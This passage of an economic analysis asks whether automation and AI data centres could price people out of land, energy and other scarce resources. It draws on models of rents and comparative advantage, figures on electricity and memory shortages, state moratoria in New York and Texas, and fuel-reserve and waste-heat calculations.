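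A fixed factor, such as land, can hurt workers even when automation is slow. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain for people. Wages keep rising if there is no fixed factor, but if a tenth of income goes to one, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce compared with machines. The fixed factor slows investment, so people have too few machines to work with to make up for the tasks they lose to automation.

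In another version of the model, which leaves out the fixed factor, AI also does research, and technology improves so fast that output and wages rise without limit. Korinek and Suh expect both technological progress and scarcity to matter in reality, but say that combining them in one model was beyond the scope of their paper. They therefore leave open how long wages might rise before scarcity stopped the increase.

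### Humans and machines in the same market

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied how adding one machine worker affects everyone else. The machine earns the value of what it adds to production. It also makes labour slightly more plentiful, which lowers wages and raises the income of whoever owns the other inputs. Korinek and Stiglitz proved that this loss and gain are equal. If 100 workers earn $10 an hour and one more machine cuts the wage to $9.95, the workers together lose $5 an hour, and the owners of land and capital gain $5.

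If people can build more of every input, owners' gains don't last, because investors respond to the higher returns by building more capital. Wages then recover to their old level, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. If one of the inputs is land, wages stay down and landowners end up with the gains. Even when wages buy as many factory goods as before, workers can be worse off because richer buyers may take the housing sites near the centre and leave workers with long commutes.

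Korinek took this further by treating machines as a population of their own. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes his framework, in which people and intelligent machines both consume scarce resources to survive. Machines get better at producing things and at turning energy and silicon into more machines, while people need about as much food and space as ever. At first the two populations hardly compete, because people have little use for silicon, and trade with machines makes people richer. Later, machines become numerous enough to bid up the prices of land and energy.

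In his model, the human population can shrink without anyone starving. People may decide to have fewer children than it takes to replace themselves because homes are so expensive. This would be hard to recognise as crowding out, since birth rates can fall for many other reasons.

### When cheap goods raise rents and when they lower them

People sometimes assume that if machines make most goods almost free, everyone will spend the savings on the few things that remain scarce, and rents will soar. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this depends on how people respond to the low prices. In his model, people buy a good that machines make, a scarce good such as land, and everything else. Total rent on the scarce good is

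pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

The left side is the price p of the scarce good times its fixed quantity S. M is the economy's stock of ordinary resources, qX is spending on the automated good, and β/γ measures how much people value the scarce good compared with everything else. Rent rises with automation only if spending on the automated good falls.

Suppose M is 100 and people value the scarce good and everything else equally. If they spend 60 on automated goods, rent is 40. If those goods become so cheap that people can buy all they want for 20, rent doubles to 80. But if people respond to the lower prices by buying so much more that they spend 80, rent falls to 20. Cheaper plates leave people more money for land, because few people want ten times as many plates. Cheaper air travel may leave them less, because they may fly so often that they spend more on it than before.

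How quickly people tire of extra units decides the outcome. Song measures this by the curvature of demand, with the dividing line at 1. In his simulations, automation lowers the scarce good's price by 3.7 units when curvature is 0.6, leaves it unchanged at 1, and raises it by 7.1 when curvature is 1.8. These numbers are synthetic, so they don't show which case describes a real economy. Song also discloses that he used AI tools extensively, including for the algebra, and that the proofs still need a final manual check. The equation for rent is reliable enough, because it follows from adding up everyone's budget.

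Song's model is a poor rebuttal to Barnett, though, because its automated producers use no land. However much they produce, only consumers bid for land, so the model describes how people compete for it as goods become cheaper. If machines also need sites and solar farms, their demand adds to that of consumers, and rents could rise even where they would fall under Song's equation.

His treatment of computing is more useful here. Suppose a country has a fixed stock of chips. If better software lets each chip do more and demand for the output stays the same, the chips' owners eventually earn almost nothing from scarcity. If the chips put a hard limit on output and people still want more, the owners keep earning a scarcity rent. The same reasoning applies to land and metals, whose owners keep earning a scarcity rent only as long as users want more than the fixed supply can provide.

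### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply to this argument with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The best-known version of this reply about AI is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024). It borrows a textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because an hour the investor spends typing is an hour not spent on deals.

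Smith applies this to computing power. Suppose a unit of computing could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor could provide an appointment worth only $200. It still makes sense to leave the appointment to the doctor, because using the AI for it would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. As long as computing is scarce, people keep the jobs where their relative disadvantage is smallest, and in a very rich society those jobs might pay well.

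Barnett answers that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not their size. Suppose a machine can bake 1,000 loaves or record 100 songs an hour, so it gives up ten loaves for each song. A person can bake one loaf or record half a song an hour. The person can earn almost five loaves an hour, instead of one, by selling songs to the machine's owner. But if a room costs six loaves for every hour worked, the person still can't afford it. Korinek makes the same point about the terms of the exchange in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*.

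Smith had conceded most of this in his original essay. The secretary keeps his job because there is only one investor, whose hours are limited. Limited computing power can protect people's jobs in the same way, because people don't need chips to think. But people and machines both need energy, and Smith accepts that AI owners could bid up its price until people can't afford fuel or food. He doubts this will happen, partly because chip factories are so expensive. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of building one doubles every four years. He also expects governments to step in before people starve.

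Smith goes further in an update to the essay, claiming that no amount of computing could make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society always finds more valuable uses for computing. This is true of the best uses, but the market price of computing depends on the least valuable use that still receives any. If firms can keep building chips, they will do so until an additional chip would earn only what it costs to make and run. Employers will then weigh human wages against that cost, however rich the society is.

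When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he called for some legal limit on data centres. He and Barnett therefore disagree much less than their titles suggest. Both think wages could hold up if something restricts machines but not people, and could collapse if the main limits are land and energy.

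Smith offers two historical cases of rich buyers taking what poorer people needed. Agriculture uses most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households short, and historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. The Indian case is the closer parallel, because old legal rights to the Colorado's water matter at least as much as who would pay most for it today.

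### Are workers like horses?

Wassily Leontief, whose input-output tables Binder used, compared workers with horses, which were replaced once engines could do their work. Their comparative advantage in pulling things did not prevent this. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, so even if some human jobs survived, there might not be enough of them.

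Horses are good evidence that a worker's market value can fall below the cost of keeping it alive, but much weaker evidence that machines starve workers by competing for their food. Tractors and lorries ran on oil, so replacing horses freed land that had grown their feed, and Smith points out that calories became cheaper over the period. In his account, the resources horses lost were city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them. The loss of city land fits the resource-competition argument well, but the evidence on feed, the resource a horse needs most, counts against it.

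AI could displace more farmland than the oil-powered tractor did, because solar farms can occupy fields that grew food, while oil wells rarely do so on a large scale. The size of this effect depends on how much land machines would need, which we can't estimate from the history of the horse.

The comparison with horses also fails on ownership and political power. Horses owned no pasture and could not vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. Owners stopped paying for a horse when its work no longer covered its upkeep. A person whose wage falls below subsistence may still own a house, collect a pension, or vote for a candidate who promises to raise their income.

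### Why ownership changes who loses

In the hundredfold example, a hectare came to cost 1,500 hours of work. Anyone who already owned one could rent it out for $18,900 a year and live on the income. Rising rents threaten people who will have to buy or rent land, above all young people with no inheritance and tenants whose leases are about to end.

Song's model includes a formula for how much of the scarce good each person gets to use:

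share of use = (1 − δ) × share of other purchasing power + δ × share of ownership

Here δ is the fraction that people spend on the scarce good, out of what they have left after buying automated goods. Owning land protects people even when they are poor in every other way. Suppose land is the scarce good, δ is one half, and people have only 1 per cent of all other purchasing power. If they own 1 per cent of the land, they use 1 per cent of it. If they own all of it, they use just over half and choose to rent out the rest, because they also want other things.

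However, dividing land more equally doesn't always make access more equal. If people with little cash own most of the land, it makes up for their lack of money, and dividing it equally between them and the rich would leave them with less than before.

Shares in robot companies are another possible protection, but few people own enough of them. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. For US shares it exceeds 0.9, according to an estimate by Trammell and Patel that Growiec and colleagues cite. *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why this mattered less in the past. Extra hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, so wages rose as capital accumulated. Robots can do the workers' job, so most of the gains can stay with the robots' owners.

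Governments could spread ownership more widely. Growiec and colleagues compare cash payments to everyone with universal basic capital, which gives each person a share of the income from companies. They favour basic capital because its payments grow with the capital stock, provided people can't sell their shares. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) recommend a tax-funded basic income if capital owners would otherwise receive all the income.

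Neither shares in machines nor cash payments necessarily keep up with the cost of land. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go to physical capital eventually, but their equations leave out land. In the table's first column, where producers can easily replace land, landowners receive 1 per cent of income, so shares in machines would protect people well. In the last column, landowners receive 92 per cent, and shares in machines would be worth little. A cash payment set as a fixed fraction of total output would rise 63-fold in the middle column, the same as rent. In the last column, it would rise only 9-fold while rent rose 84-fold.

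A dividend paid from land rents avoids this problem. If a government taxed all the rent on land and divided the money equally, each person would receive enough to rent an equal share of the land, whatever the elasticity. Such a tax does little economic harm, because owners can't move land abroad or make less of it. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that taxing these windfalls could leave workers no worse off than before the machines arrived. A full tax on rent would be extreme, though, and assessors often struggle to separate the value of a site from that of the building on it. The tax would also raise little today, when natural resources earn under 5 per cent of income, but the revenue would grow as land became scarcer.

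A government could also limit the number of machines competing for resources. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The cap would create by law the kind of limit that Smith's argument depends on, one that restricts machines but not people. Companies would have a strong reason to build where the cap didn't apply, so the policy would probably require agreement between countries.

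Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that it may be necessary to ban people from selling their land and energy rights to machines. If a machine could earn more from a field than any human farmer could, it would offer the farmer more than the field was worth to them, and many owners would accept. Each sale might make sense for the seller, but the seller's grandchildren would have to rent land at whatever price it had reached by then. A ban would create what they call a type of human "reservation", where people kept using their own land and energy whatever the market price. Like all ownership, it would work only as long as the machines respected property rights.

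## Shortages when demand grows faster than supply can be built

Land stays scarce in Barnett's model because nobody can make more of it. Gas turbines, power lines and memory chips can also be scarce for a while, because making more of them takes time. A company can order a thousand servers in an afternoon, but the power line to supply them may take years to plan and build. Until the line is finished, buyers compete for the electricity that existing lines can carry, much as they would for a fixed amount of land. This can happen even when the gas, sunlight and metal needed to produce the electricity are plentiful.

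A simple calculation shows how large the gap can get. Suppose suppliers start building only when orders arrive, and each project takes L years. Today's capacity then matches the demand of L years ago. If demand grows by a fraction g each year, the share of demand that suppliers cannot meet is

shortfall = 1 − 1/(1 + g)^L

World electricity demand grew by 3 per cent in 2025 and data-centre demand by 17 per cent, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). If supply lags demand by five years, the first growth rate leaves 14 per cent of demand unmet and the second leaves 54 per cent. The real gap is smaller, because utilities build ahead of demand and high prices persuade some buyers to wait. But building ahead requires a forecast, and if the forecast is too high, somebody has to pay for idle power stations.

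### A small share of world electricity and a large share of Virginia's

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA puts the figure for 2025 at 485 TWh, which works out at about 1.7 per cent. It projects 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. These totals include ordinary websites, video and office software. Consumption at data centres built mainly for AI grew much faster than the total, by 50 per cent in 2025.

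We calculate from the IEA's figures that data centres accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes (Bloomberg, *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*, 2026). In the United States, however, data centres caused half of the growth, according to Paraskova's *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025* (2026).

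The differences are larger still between smaller areas:

| Area | Year | Data centres' share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2024 | 1.5% |
| United States | 2024 | 4.5% |
| Ireland | 2023 | about 21% |
| Virginia | 2023 | about 25% |

The US and Virginian figures come from *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) by Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who has long argued for efficiency over new power stations. The Irish figure comes from a UN University report, cited in *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news article from Insider.gr. Irish data centres used more electricity than all the country's urban homes, and the electricity authority stopped approving new data centres around Dublin.

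The local shares matter more than the global one, because electricity reaches only the places that power lines connect. Data centres also cluster where there are tax breaks, cheap power and helpful regulators. Lovins reports that Northern Virginia has more than 150 large ones, and that developers there have signed contracts for 40 gigawatts (GW) more, about eight times what the existing ones use.

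### Turbines and memory chips

Some of the shortage is of equipment rather than energy. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA. In May of that year, Lovins wrote that manufacturers were sold out for more than six years ahead.

Some American data centre developers who can't get a grid connection are building their own gas power stations. They then have to queue for turbines instead, and this queue is probably longer because each site needs its own spare turbines, whereas a grid can share spare capacity among thousands of customers. The IEA calculates that these sites need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Satellite images showed that land clearing or construction had started at only about a fifth of the projects.

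Share prices give some evidence of what investors expect to be scarce. The IEA found that the AI boom had not raised the value of energy companies in general, because data centres are too small a part of the energy market. But shares in some companies, including makers of turbines and electrical equipment, did become more closely tied to AI. Investors seem to expect high profits from the equipment that turns fuel into usable electricity, not from a general energy shortage.

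Memory chips are the clearest case of AI companies taking a product from other buyers. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips that supply data very quickly. The IEA expects the shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. People who never use AI are affected too, because the same few companies make the memory for phones and laptops and can switch production between the two.

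Suppose a factory can make 300 units of ordinary memory a month, and each unit of high-bandwidth memory takes as much capacity as three ordinary units. If the owner switches a third of the factory to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 33 units of that and 200 ordinary units, which leaves phone makers a third less ordinary memory to bid for. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in one quarter. A month earlier Micron, one of the three largest memory manufacturers, had announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply bigger customers.

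This fits the argument's fourth premise, that machine uses take resources from living users, and it happened through ordinary purchases. But people were losing access to cheap laptops, which is much less serious than losing food or shelter. The memory industry also has a history of overbuilding. After the pandemic shortages, manufacturers added so much capacity that prices fell sharply in 2022 and 2023.

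### Household electricity bills

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills, because much of a bill pays for power stations and lines that cost the same however much electricity people use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh. If the existing equipment can handle the extra demand, the $1 billion is spread over 12 TWh and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on lines and power stations, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. If the extra spending is $200 million a year, the charge stays at 10 cents, because the data centre adds as much fixed cost per kilowatt-hour as existing customers already pay.

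Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that faster growth in electricity demand tended to lower average retail prices, after inflation. Their comparison covers all kinds of demand, in a period when many grids had spare capacity, so we can't infer from it what a gigawatt of new data centres would do to a grid that is already full.

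Electricity prices can rise sharply when supply is short, as they did in the capacity market run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available when demand peaks, and it pays every winner the price of the most expensive offer it needs to accept. A small shortage therefore raises the payment to every power station. In the auction for 2025–26, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction without actual and forecast data-centre demand, and attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost to that demand.

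Most of this money went to the owners of existing power stations. It was mainly a scarcity rent, like the extra income of landowners in Barnett's model. But unlike land, power stations can be built, and high capacity prices give investors a reason to build more of them.

The two findings are compatible. The IEA expects growing demand to lower prices where there is surplus supply and raise them where supply is tight. It says data centres carry a particular risk because they are built faster than new power stations and developers often ask for larger connections than they use at first.

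Who pays also depends on the rules. Lovins cites an independent state study in Virginia, which estimated that household bills could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. That would hurt poor families, but it is well short of the severe scarcity that the resource-competition argument predicts. Lovins proposes that developers guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance, so that other customers don't have to pay for a power station built for a data centre that never opens. Texas regulators have proposed a similar contract. Large customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill based on the peak demand they had reserved, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

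### Water, land and the UN University report

Data centres use water directly when they evaporate it for cooling, and indirectly when power stations do the same. Cooling can strain the water supply in a dry district but have little effect in a wet one. *Data Drain* (2025), an article from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, argues that many American communities have used tax breaks to attract data centres without being prepared for the land, water and power the centres need.

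Public information about individual data centres is poor. When Texas tried to survey their use of water and power, some did not comply, and Governor Greg Abbott gave this as one reason for ordering an audit in August 2026. About 95 per cent of the projects in the audit eventually replied, but by 3 December the developers of only six of the more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Without these figures, residents can't easily tell whether a proposed data centre would use as much water as a golf course or a town.

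*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a UN University report published in June, gives the most widely reported global estimate. It assigns water and land footprints to each unit of electricity that data centres use. The land footprint includes energy infrastructure, reservoirs and fuel extraction, so it is far larger than the data centre sites. *AI's environmental cost threatens water, land resources for billions by 2030* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) lists the report's projections for 2030 as 945 TWh of electricity, 9.3 trillion litres of water and more than 14,500 square kilometres of land.

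The report compares the water to the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. That works out to about 20 litres per person per day, a bare minimum for drinking, cooking and washing. The total is about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw worldwide each year. The land is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's land surface. The comparison with Africa conveys the scale but might wrongly suggest that data centres would take this water from Africans. Most of it would come from river basins on other continents.

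Headlines that attribute these totals to AI also overstate its part, because the totals cover all data centres. According to Bug's *Potrebe AI-ja za vodom do 2030. usporedive s potrebama 1,3 milijarde ljudi*, a Croatian article about the report, AI uses about 20 per cent of data centres' electricity now and could use up to 40 per cent in 2030. If its shares of their water and land use match its share of their electricity, AI would account for at most 3.7 trillion litres and 5,800 square kilometres in 2030.

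The IEA had already published the same electricity projection, 945 TWh for 2030, in its 2025 report, so the agreement between the two organisations is probably not independent evidence.

A more basic problem is that the footprints, which work out at nearly 10 litres of water and 0.015 square metres of land per annual kilowatt-hour, seem to be averages over existing power stations. If so, they attribute to data centres a share of the evaporation from reservoirs built decades ago. A new data centre doesn't increase that evaporation, and is more likely to cause someone to build a gas plant or a solar farm, whose water and land needs may be very different.

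According to Insider.gr, the report also found that switching from coal to bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70 per cent, but makes its water footprint more than 30 times as large and its land footprint 100 times as large. A company that promised only low-carbon electricity could therefore compete much harder for farmland.

### Earlier forecasts of computing demand

In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Lovins recounts that senior officials believed such claims and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power stations, at great cost to investors. In 2023 data centres used only 4.4 per cent of US electricity, and adding home computers and phone networks would still leave the total far below half. The deregulation of electricity markets also encouraged the building boom.

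Requests for power can exaggerate demand in the same way. A developer who wants one data centre may apply in several places and build wherever the connection comes first, so utilities count the same project several times. In February 2025 Texas had requests for 99 GW of new demand. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that requests had reached 474 GW by July 2026, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, compared with the state's record peak demand of 91 GW.

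ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, sorted these projects in September. According to the National Law Review, it put 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier that needs more study, and excluded 302.2 GW from the first round. The top-tier total is much more believable, but it would still raise the record peak by nearly three-quarters if all those projects were built and drew full power at the same time.

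Lovins expected data centres to cause 5 to 10 per cent of world growth in electricity demand until 2030, and the 2025 figure of about 8 per cent fits. He also thought they could plausibly cause about a quarter of US growth over the rest of the decade, but they caused half of it in 2025. Although one year is too short to establish a trend, his warning about an electricity bubble looks less convincing for the United States than it did when he wrote it. The IEA found that data-centre demand in 2025 had grown in line with its earlier projections.

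Longer forecasts remain very uncertain because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA, while new uses such as video generation and AI agents can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The UN University report estimates that ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day use about 383 gigawatt-hours a year. This is less than a thousandth of what data centres consume, so counting chatbot prompts would be of little use for forecasting demand in 2030.

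### New York and Texas restrict new data centres

The shortages have also led to political limits on data centres. In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup opposed building data centres in their communities, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which criticises the restrictions. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

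New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on large data centres on 14 July. The order suspends state environmental permits for one year for projects that would use more than 50 megawatts, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). It will probably have little immediate effect on demand, because developers were planning only six new data centres in the state as of February.

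The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June. It would create separate electricity and water rates for data centres and require them to use 90 per cent renewable energy by 2040, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was still on its way to the governor on 2 December. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The executive order applies in the meantime.

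Unlike New York's pause, the one in Texas affects the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States. On 3 August Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection, and ERCOT stopped allowing data centres of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. In September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data-centre permits. The agency resumed issuing them in mid-November, before ERCOT had published its findings. As of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to the National Law Review. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

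The pause may not apply to data centres with their own power stations or to those in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's area, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Environmental groups noticed in October that the state was still approving some construction permits, contrary to Abbott's order. Developers can also move to other states, and a few companies hope eventually to put data centres in orbit.

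Even so, the Texas case is evidence that the richest bidder doesn't always get the resource. Some of the world's most valuable companies were ready to pay for electricity, and Governor Abbott stopped them with a letter. He then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports. Other issues no doubt affected the result. But unlike Leontief's horses, Texans can vote, so they will have some say over how much of their grid goes to machines.

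### When a shortage ends

The data-centre boom shows that machines can compete with people for resources long before they can do all human work. Demand from a few very wealthy companies was enough to raise the price of memory worldwide and of electricity across much of the United States.

Such a shortage can last as long as demand keeps growing. In the formula at the start of this section, the shortfall depends on how fast demand grows and how long suppliers take to respond, not on how long the shortage has lasted. If demand kept growing by 17 per cent a year and suppliers never learned to build ahead, they would always be 54 per cent short. The gap closes when demand slows, or when suppliers anticipate growth or find ways to build faster.

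Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.59 a year for a fully automated economy, which is about 80 per cent annually when compounded continuously. If supply took five years to build, that growth would leave 95 per cent of demand unmet. In practice the economy would grow more slowly, because factories can't run without the missing power stations. Slow construction would therefore raise people's bills, but it would also give them some protection by limiting how many machines could compete with them. Binder's fast growth requires machines to shorten the delays too, and his adjusted figures assume construction times of about a year.

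We cannot tell from the present boom whether energy or materials would be permanently scarce in such an economy. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at 17 per cent a year, it would take about 26 years to reach the world's current total, and the IEA already expects growth to slow somewhat before 2030. Data centres also don't build copies of themselves. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent by 2035, partly because that growth would be concentrated in knowledge-intensive services. Binder's economy would consist largely of construction, machinery and metals, which need far more energy and material per dollar of output.

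If scarcity were permanent rather than temporary, prices would stay well above the cost of adding new supply even after suppliers had had time to build, as land rents do in Barnett's model. Or the cost of new supply would keep rising, as it might for copper if miners had to use poorer and poorer ore. Investors have ordered turbines and memory factories that will not be ready for several years, so today's high prices fit either case. Prices in the early 2030s will be much better evidence, particularly if demand is still growing by then.

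## Energy supply and waste heat

Utilities can build more power stations, so the electricity shortages caused by the data-centre boom may be temporary. Energy would stay scarce only if the Earth had too little of it, or if using more did too much damage.

The world used more than 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, 1.7 per cent more than the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, so this is an average power of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 2.3 kilowatts per person, which is enough to keep an electric kettle on day and night.

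Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that fossil fuels supplied 86.2 per cent of the total. Such totals are the right ones for measuring heat because they include the energy that engines and power stations waste, which also warms the air. Carbon Brief objects that including this wasted energy overstates the contribution of fossil fuels.

### How long the fuels would last

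The second column of this table comes from Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026). The other columns show how long each fuel would last if it supplied all the world's energy, starting from the paper's figure for present use, 633 exajoules a year (about 20 TW).

| Fuel | Remaining resources (exajoules) | Years at present use | Years if use grows 2.3% a year | Years if use doubles every year |
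|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 578,000 | 910 | 135 | 9.3 |
| Oil | 33,400 | 53 | 35 | 5.2 |
| Natural gas | 27,400 | 43 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Uranium, in present reactors | 5,620 | 9 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Deuterium, for fusion | 15.8 trillion | 25 billion | 890 | 34 |

The last two columns use the formula

years = ln(1 + gR/D) / g

where R is the amount of fuel, D is present yearly use and g is the continuous growth rate. The logarithm makes even huge stocks run out quickly. Coal that would last nine centuries at the present rate lasts nine years if use doubles annually, and finding ten times as much coal would add only about three more.

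The uranium figure is low because present reactors release less than 1 per cent of the energy in mined uranium. Breeder reactors, which turn most of the remaining uranium into fuel, could make the supply last perhaps a hundred times as long. Deuterium is a form of hydrogen found in seawater, and nobody has yet built a commercial power station that can use it.

The Earth absorbs sunlight at a rate of about 121,000 TW, some 6,000 times the rate at which people use energy. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in under 13 years. At 2.3 per cent annual growth, it would take about 380 years. Collecting all of that sunlight would take the light that plants need.

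Oil is likely to run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a third of this, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that now exist. Making a second set would take another 500 billion, plus the oil people would burn in the meantime, for a total of 700 billion to 1,000 billion. An economy five times the present size would need 2,500 billion to 3,500 billion barrels, and Binder counts only 1,500 billion left.

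Binder's conclusion that oil could not support such an economy depends on which oil he counts. Nachtrieb and Smith use an International Energy Agency figure of about 6,200 billion barrels, which would be enough. Much of the additional oil is probably very expensive to extract. Binder leaves out oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, because perhaps only a sixth of it is recoverable, and only at very high cost. Even among the sources he includes, break-even prices differ widely, with Middle Eastern oil at about $27 a barrel and Arctic oil at about $90. High prices would probably make a growing economy switch away from oil before it ran out.

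Gas would last longer, because people have used only 16 per cent of what they could recover, compared with about half of the oil. Binder estimates that building an economy five times the present size would bring this to 48 per cent, and ten times the present size to 88 per cent. (One passage in his appendix says that gas, like oil, gives out at about twice the present economy, but his own figures contradict it.)

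The main limit on burning coal is the damage it would do to the climate. Binder puts proved reserves at 1,055 billion tonnes and total recoverable resources at over 10,000 billion. A tonne of coal releases somewhat more than two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and climate scientists' central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 0.45 °C. Burning the reserves would therefore warm the Earth by about another 1 °C, and burning all the resources might add ten times as much.

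### Growth without fossil fuels

Binder calculated how fast an automated economy could grow if a single technology supplied its electricity and electricity replaced fuel everywhere else. He assumed that electric equipment needs a third as much energy as the fuel-burning equipment it replaces. The rates below use his emergency level of utilisation and include robots and computing, but not construction delays. The last column shows the result of ten uninterrupted years of growth at each rate.

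| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 11 | 2,700 times |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 14 | 330 times |
| Nuclear, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 | 150 times |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 | 90 times |

Growth slows because clean power stations need more equipment for each unit of electricity, and factories that make panels and batteries can't make other machines at the same time. Batteries account for most of solar's disadvantage. Binder gets 0.68 for solar without them, but then the factories would have no power at night. Four hours of storage would not last until morning, so the economy would have to add more batteries, use another source of power, or leave machines idle for much of the day, and each of these would slow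 growth further.

The doubled mining costs in Binder's main estimate therefore don't allow enough for giving up fossil fuels. Without fossil fuels, the rate would be 0.45 or 0.50 a year before subtracting the effect of construction delays, so it would probably fall short of his adjusted rate of 0.59.

Still, a rate of 0.45 means growth of 57 per cent a year. Solar output grew by 30 per cent in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), while total energy supply grew by less than 2 per cent. Giving up fossil fuels would therefore slow an automated economy, but it would still grow far faster than normal.

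If oil and gas became ten times as costly to extract, Binder's fossil-fuel economy would grow at only 0.41 a year, more slowly than either the solar or the nuclear one. Investors who cared only about growth would switch away from oil and gas at some point between five and ten times the present cost. This wouldn't reliably protect the climate, because they could switch to coal.

### Calculating the warming from waste heat

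Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's brakes warm the air, and a computer turns all its electricity into heat. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) point out in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* that even light from an LED becomes heat when something absorbs it. A more efficient machine does more work with the same energy, but that work also becomes heat, usually through friction.

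The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to get warmer. Dividing the extra heat by the planet's area gives the added heating in watts per square metre. Dividing that by the climate feedback parameter, the extra heat that each square metre sends into space for every degree of warming, gives the eventual rise in temperature:

warming = P / (A × λ)

P is the power people use, A is the Earth's surface area (5.1 × 10^14 square metres) and λ is the feedback parameter. Climate scientists' central estimate of λ is about 1.2.

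Suppose people used 510 TW, all from nuclear reactors. Spread over Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, the added heating would be 1 watt per square metre. With λ at 1.2, this would cause about 0.8 °C of warming. The warming would be 2 °C if λ were 0.5 and about 0.6 °C if it were 1.8.

Energy use would have to double about 4.7 times to rise from 20 TW to 510 TW. It would reach that level in 2031 if it started doubling every year now, or around 2169 if it grew by 2.3 per cent a year.

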